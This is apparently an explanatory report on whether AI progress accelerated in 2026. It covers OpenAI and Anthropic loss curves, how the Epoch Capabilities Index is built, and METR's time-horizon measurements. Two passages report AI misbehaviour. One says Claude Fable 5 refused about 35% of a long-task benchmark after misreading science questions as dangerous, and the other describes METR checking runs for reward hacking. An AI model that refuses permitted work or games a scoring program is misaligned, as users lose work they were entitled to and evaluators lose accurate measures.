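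For the same reason, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss understates the change in how fast effective compute grew. Under a scaling law, the effective compute required rises faster than in proportion to the fall in loss. With the invented constants from earlier and a starting loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year takes 1.8 times the effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 takes about 140 times. Measured in orders of magnitude, the second is almost nine times as much growth. The real constants are not public, but the sevenfold figure would be an understatement on any curve of this shape.

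Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of time on the horizontal axis. This would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods.

### What could have caused it

A takeoff would look something like this bend, because AI systems that had become good at research would help engineers find better training methods, and loss would start falling faster. The dates roughly match, since early 2026 is also when many people noticed a large improvement in coding agents. Mowshowitz thinks the data should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

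However, pretraining takes weeks or months, and the research behind it starts earlier. The agents of early 2026 can have done little for models that came out in February or March, where the bend begins, though they could have helped with GPT-6.2. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, understands him to mean advances to which AI contributes. If so, Pachocki seems to expect the main effect of AI on pretraining research to come in the future.

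In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its last successful large run had used. Once it had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and scale up several times in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which would fit into the five or six months that gw counts between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, the ordinary account to be ruled out before accepting a more exciting one, rather than an established fact,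 and criticises METR for leaving it out.

The flat stretch supports this account. Spread evenly over the 44 months from GPT-4's release to Pachocki's post, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 comes to about 0.04 a year, a respectable pace for a quantity that gets harder to reduce. On this view, research continued at an ordinary speed without accelerating, while the charted loss stayed flat and then caught up. The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If the fall came from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare compute. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should continue at the new rate or get faster.

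The bend could also be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to one with a larger vocabulary from GPT-4o onwards. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4's total loss on a file of 1,000 tokens is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 900 tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss of 1.01 per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the switch may have hidden a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the curve look too flat. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so this can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

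The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but concedes that it is possible and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. One form of the objection is that OpenAI tested its models on code and newer models train on more code, so a model could get better at the test without getting better at predicting text in general. Raschka mentions that laboratories still adjust the share of code in the training mix to improve their models.

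A study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, bears on this objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the log-perplexity of base models on three mixes of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. All of it was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the results for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result was much the same with each. A test on code therefore seems a fair stand-in for a broader one, at least for open models. OpenAI's models may differ, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

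### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its most capable internal system. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. Each company uses its own test data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

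METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that they think this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

That comparison is some of the best evidence on the competing explanations. If the bend came only from OpenAI's small test set, we wouldn't expect Anthropic's curve to bend too. The contrast in earlier years favours gw's account of OpenAI, since the laboratory with the interrupted pretraining has the sharper bend. It also means the "wall" of late 2024 was at least partly OpenAI's own problem, because Anthropic kept improving its pretraining through the same period. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster. Unless that change is noise, it must have another cause, which could be AI-assisted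 research or ordinary improvements in methods or data.

Scale looks like a weaker explanation for progress at Anthropic. According to Faisal, Sam McCandlish, another of the company's co-founders, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Outsiders had assumed far more; Ryan Greenblatt guessed around 10^27 for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the models may have exceeded 10^26, but the disclosure suggests that much of the improvement came from better methods and data.

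In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself, so the next point on its curve may come late. Such a delay flattens a curve plotted against time, as OpenAI's reuse of an old base model did.

### Why loss and ability come apart

Kaplan's main argument against relying on loss uses OpenAI's own figures. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal reports. On the public index, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is somewhat smaller, at about 18 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

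These models differ mainly in their reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before that stage begins. Since o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base, the figure cannot reflect anything they learned from reinforcement learning. Loss would also miss much of what a reasoning model does with its extra time, because it measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text. OpenAI found, according to overfeed.news, that writing out a chain of thought does not lower perplexity. Working through a problem for an hour can help a model solve it even if the model gets no better at predicting existing text.

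A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score, either. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 was clearly better than o3's, yet it scored 137, twelve points below o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower limit on its abilities but not an upper one. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because it assigns zero probability to a token that appears, but it could still be extremely capable.

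Ivanov also estimated how much models improve without any change in loss. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. The date term captures gains that loss misses, such as better post-training. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not require better prediction of text. The equation fits the data well, but the sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

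Large gains from reinforcement learning can also look like a general acceleration when they reach different laboratories at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still adding posts, separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Many people credited coding agents for the change at Anthropic, but nobody had credited them for the earlier change at OpenAI, when agents were still poor. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic getting it later.

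If that is right, OpenAI's progress has alternated between its index scores and its loss. Its scores began rising faster in 2024 while its loss stayed flat. In 2026 its loss fell steeply, and one would expect its scores to start rising faster again.

### The missing break in the capability indices

In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR observed that neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own measure of model ability, has a visible trend break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They had some reason to expect one, because log-perplexity probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence.

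Their proposed explanation, as Techkoll describes it, is that a model's performance depends on how well it predicts a single token and how effectively it uses many output tokens together. A model that uses tokens well can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes over a long answer. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both the ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly. Rapid progress in using tokens could therefore have raised scores while the base model's loss barely changed, with better pretraining becoming the main source of gains in 2026. METR regards such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

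Some earlier evidence fits the idea. Epoch AI found that capabilities improved faster after laboratories began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and reasoning tokens, all within a few months. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. This is roughly what one would expect if models improved on other tests by making good use of longer, less restricted attempts, although Epoch AI also notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of this kind.

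The explanation requires a coincidence in which progress in using tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, so that the indices kept rising in a nearly straight line. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from work on using tokens to pretraining, but no published figures show that it did.

The indices may also be too imprecise to show a break yet. A recent model's ECI score is uncertain by several points, and only a few leading models have come out since February. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both scored above Epoch AI's trend line in the autumn, so a break may be starting to appear. Giving old and new OpenAI models the same tasks with a tight limit on output tokens could test METR's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should stay nearly flat through 2025 and then climb steeply in 2026, following the loss curve more closely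 than the ECI does.

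## Indices built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising in a nearly straight line through the first half of 2026, while the curve of OpenAI's training loss bent sharply. The significance of that straight line depends on how Epoch AI builds the index. Epoch AI needed a scale that could cover many years, because a single benchmark (a fixed set of problems scored from 0% to 100%) can measure progress for only a short part of that time.

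### Why a single benchmark seems to show a plateau

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports two scores from between those dates.

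| Model | Date | Score | Correct answers per error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | About 5% | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 75% | 3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | 7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 | 3.7 |

Epoch AI revised the problems during this period, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. The last column is the natural logarithm of the one before it.

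The score on this mathematics test rose by 8.4 percentage points a month between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, but by only 3.4 a month between Fable 5 and Astra. It could not have kept up its earlier pace, which would have taken it to 112% by September. The log-odds, which have no upper limit, rose by about 0.6 a month in both periods, so the smaller rise in the score does not by itself show that AI's progress in mathematics slowed over the summer.

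Astra also solved the one problem in the tier that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is.

Scores are just as uninformative near the bottom. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Scores can also level off above 0% or below 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

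### Putting different tests on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. An S-shaped function turns these into an expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. Solving for ability gives *C* = *D* + (log-odds of the score) / α, so anyone who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can convert a score into a position on the index.

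Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty but very different slopes for two real benchmarks, the programming test WeirdML and the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI. The table uses these values to compare two invented models that never took the same test.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a linking model with an ECI of 130 | 23% | 4% |
| Score of a linking model with an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
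| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Score of the new model | 70% (model A) | 90% (model B) |
| ECI of the new model | 156.0 | 155.9 |

The two linking models have scores on both tests, which is enough to calculate each test's slope and difficulty. On WeirdML, the log-odds rise from −1.21 (a score of 23%) to 0.36 (59%) over 20 index points, so the slope is 1.57/20, or about 0.08 per point. The difficulty is the ECI at which the log-odds are zero (a score of 50%), which is 145.4. The same steps give the ARC-AGI values.

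Model A scores 70% on WeirdML, which is a log-odds of 0.85. Dividing by 0.08 puts A 10.6 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 90% on ARC-AGI, which is a log-odds of 2.20, and dividing by 0.21 puts B 10.5 points above that benchmark's difficulty. The two models are therefore level, even though B's percentage is much higher.

Benchmarks with steep slopes also saturate faster. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they will cover that range in about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

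Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now combines 41 benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

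The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or training compute, so a straight-line trend in the scores over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method. The units are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper and scores 150 on the index because Epoch AI chose a more convenient scale.

Saturation can still cause problems because the formula implies infinite ability for a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI therefore counts such a score as 99.9%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 33 points above the test's difficulty, compared with 22 points for 99%. The fit also takes the model's other results into account, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of cap still matters. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

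The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI started tracking 22 more benchmarks in June and early July 2026 and added seven of the newest to the index. It also launched MirrorCode, in which a model can work for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch. The best model scored 56%. Few models do well on new tests at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes the newest benchmarks look harder than they are.

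Other indices don't always allow comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 when the model launched in June, but 50 on a later version of the index that used different tests. A trend line across the two versions would wrongly show a large drop in capability. Epoch AI avoids this problem by recalculating every model's score whenever it adds results.

### The trend before and after reasoning models

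In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for models with and without reasoning, using only models that set a record for their type. The ten non-reasoning models run from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and their scores rise by about 6 points a year. The 13 reasoning models run from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and their scores rise by about 14 points a year. The reasoning line also starts almost five points above the non-reasoning line.

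Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. According to the news site Aigazine, the rates in that analysis were 8.1 points a year before the change and 15.3 after.

The two analyses mostly describe the same events. The 8-point figure uses data from December 2021 onward, when DeepMind's Gopher scored 104. The best score reached 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, then rose by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. A single straight line through both periods rises by about 8 points a year. The newer analysis starts with GPT-4, so it includes the flat year but not the steep climb before it, and gives 6 points a year. The early scores are very uncertain (Gopher's range is 82 to 110), but if they are roughly right, progress in 2022 was about as fast as it has been since 2024, and only the year or so after GPT-4 was slow.

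The April date probably comes from looking for a bend without allowing for a jump, so we don't need to suppose that something else sped up AI in the spring of 2024. The newer analysis's two lines, extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the reasoning models' higher scores. Including the jump in the slope also makes the later rate look slightly higher, which would help explain why the earlier estimate was 15 and the newer one is 14.

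### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The September analysis builds on *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an April 2026 Epoch AI study that applied the same test to four measures of capability.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks, with data from March 2022 | Acceleration |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Length of the tasks models complete | Acceleration |
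| Mathematics index | Competition and research problems, including FrontierMath | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | No acceleration |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

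A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even if it is only fitting noise, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the next six months. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the series. To test how fragile the ranking was, it also left out individual models or short stretches of data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

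The straight line did clearly worse on three of the four measures. The pair of separate lines was the best overall choice for those three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But on each measure, some of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

This limits what the study can show about takeoff. A single change of slope in 2024 and an ongoing acceleration would both fit the data better than a straight line. The September analysis favours a single change, because the best reasoning models stayed close to a straight line for 21 months. The high scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came later. Epoch AI has also noted that its original method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

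WeirdML V2 is weak evidence that progress on some skills did not speed up, because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change unless it was large.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Some critics accept that benchmarks can rank models but doubt that they can measure the distance between them. On the ECI, that distance depends on the S-shaped function. A rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%, because each adds 1 to the log-odds. Nobody has shown that these are equal improvements in ability. Another S-shaped function could keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them. Statements such as "progress is steady" would depend partly on which function Epoch AI chose.

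Epoch AI agrees that a score or a slope has no meaning on its own, but says that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. It argues that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because models from before and after 2024 occupy different parts of the scale, and comparing their slopes works only if a point represents the same improvement in both.

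Smoothly stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, or the reverse, but it cannot remove a jump or straighten a sharp bend. It also leaves the ratio of the slopes just before and just after the bend unchanged. The jump and bend of 2024 should therefore remain after any such change. The line since then might not stay straight, so its straightness is poor evidence against a gradual acceleration.

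The distortion could be abrupt, however. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and reasoning over several steps, where reasoning models are strongest. If these tests replaced older ones just as reasoning models arrived, the scale could have changed at the same time. The formula corrects for differences in difficulty and slope, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, shows no bend, which is what we would expect if the change of tests caused the bend elsewhere.

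METR's time horizon provides some outside support. Ho and colleagues found that their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. But the time horizon also combines sets of short and long tasks, so it could share some of the distortion. A stronger check would be to test models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of tests with shallow slopes and a wide range of difficulty.

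A plateau would be easier to recognise than an acceleration. If new models stopped beating old ones on tests that still had room for improvement, the ranking alone would show it, however the index spaced their scores.

### The emphasis on mathematics and code

All three measures on which progress sped up in the April study concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that laboratories have deliberately targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Models may not have improved at the same rate in writing, management or legal advice. Epoch AI said the main limit on its study was a shortage of benchmarks that cover enough generations of models, and it wanted more benchmarks from other fields.

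The choice of tests also affects how companies compare. Ho and colleagues compared models' real scores with those their formula predicted. Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. A single number doesn't show such differences, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

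Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the main index. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall.

The narrow range of the evidence is less of a problem for judging takeoff than for judging effects on the wider economy. AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, so faster progress in those subjects could speed up research even if other skills lagged. That progress would not show that AI was improving as quickly at most jobs.

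Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which makes the index overestimate those models' capabilities. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so those models may be further behind than their scores suggest. Companies can publish only their best results, which Epoch AI tries to counter by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that include bad scores as well as good ones.

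Safety restrictions can lower scores. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It misclassified science questions as dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology and passed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. When testers count refusals as failures, the score reflects what users can get from the product but may understate the underlying model's ability.

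### Unreliable answers and missing abilities

Benchmark scores usually show how often a model gets a question right, but not whether it would get the same question right every time. Google researchers tested this with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

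Small error rates add up quickly in long tasks. If a model has an independent 3% chance of failing at each step and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete five steps 86% of the time, but 100 steps only 5% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

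The exam is designed to find weaknesses, so its results don't represent everyday use. They also can't show by themselves whether progress is slowing. Reliability may be improving faster or slower than peak performance, and finding out would require similar tests of several model generations. But the results explain how a model can nearly saturate a difficult benchmark and still make simple mistakes.

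Some abilities may also appear much later than a model's overall score would suggest. For example, models first learned from practice on EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board-game test, in the autumn of 2026. When Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence of such learning in July, the ECI record had already risen about 26 points since o1-mini.

The formula helps explain why an index gives little warning of such changes. If every model scores near zero on a test, the test barely affects their relative positions, so lacking the ability it measures hardly lowers the leading models' index scores. Once some models acquire the ability, their scores may rise by only a few points, even if it lets them do useful work they could not do before.

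## Tasks timed against human experts

METR measures a model's time horizon in the hours a skilled person would need for a task. This unit is more familiar than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no meaning outside the index. METR has charted models' time horizons against their release dates since March 2025. Some people read the chart as the early part of a takeoff, and others as the lower half of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

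### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from seconds to many hours and that a program can score. To time each task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of 1 × 4.

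The AI then attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

The constant α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires odds of four to one, which is a log-odds of 1.39.

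In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the LessWrong user tdo lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39/2.45, about 0.57.

| Task length | Log-odds | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.70 | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
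| 1 hour | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.02 | 26% |
| 16 hours | −1.59 | 17% |

Success falls off gradually. On this curve, GPT-5 fails a third of one-hour tasks but still completes a quarter of eight-hour ones.

The curve's shape is a convenient choice rather than a theory of how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a rule in which success decays exponentially with human time, which assumes that each extra minute carries the same risk of failure. On a set of mathematical programming problems, both ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The exponential rule fits GPT-5's results on METR's tasks less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR found 25 minutes.

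Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 1-hour to 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 37 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 19 months |

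### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model consistently succeeds or fails on many of the individual tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. When an AI attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from the fitted probabilities if the attempts had been independent. Running a model again on the same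 tasks therefore adds little information, and a more precise horizon requires more tasks.

METR's human times come from capable testers who don't know the project in advance, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon can represent less than eight hours of that employee's work.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness". According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

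It is less clear how well the method carries over to other fields. METR reports similar exponential trends elsewhere, though with very different time horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR analysis in which how long humans took was a poor predictor of AI success at video-understanding tasks. They also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon has little meaning in a field where human completion time barely predicts AI success.

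### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon to a working month of 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, which would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at the seven-month rate.

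| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |

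These figures come from two versions of the task suite, so small differences between rows mean little. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. Some of the other models were no longer available, and some were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

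*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent repeat of the first, and their agreement is weaker support than it appears. But the revision did change the estimate of recent progress, with the horizon now doubling about every four months among models released in 2024 and 2025.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of their lengths were measured by timing people, and the rest are estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the benchmark was nearly saturated. She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but that figure had already made her forecast for the end of 2026 look too low.

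The interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide for the exact number to be trusted much. Its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end, a difference of 3.6 doublings, which would take over a year even at the fastest rate in the table. At the lower end, Opus 4.6 would hardly have improved on Opus 4.5. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview's lower bound of 8.5 hours is more informative than its central estimate, because even the lower bound is well above anything from 2025.

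Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these wide intervals suggest. Much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which all the models share, so an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise several models' time horizons together.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its replacement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new task set, Time Horizon 2 (TH2), and found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

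TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Longer tasks make the suite harder to saturate, but they also make human timing much more expensive. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled labour, or ten working weeks, and some might fail. Longer horizons therefore depend more on estimated task lengths.

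The change from four months to 3.6 is only 10%. It is good evidence that fast growth continued on automatically scored tasks, but weak evidence that growth sped up further, since the tasks changed at the same time.

METR also uses its Capability Index, the MCI. An index can in principle compare models on tasks that nobody has timed, which becomes more useful as tasks get longer. It can also be used to check whether a change in the time horizon reflects a change in ability, though it doesn't measure how many hours of human work a model can do. METR later found no break in the MCI in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's training loss, which suggests steady progress.

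The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even so, the models had improved. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a model can clear the bar without being useful to METR's own researchers. Such broad grades also can't show whether progress is exponential, linear or slowing. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

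The gap between the two kinds of task probably exists because reinforcement learning suits code and mathematics, while it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction. People may not know for months whether such a choice was right, and laboratories' own work involves many of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work at 80% success, and 41 times Google's.

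A tenfold yearly gain on checkable tasks could speed up the programming and experiments in AI research while leaving people to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Errors in the human times

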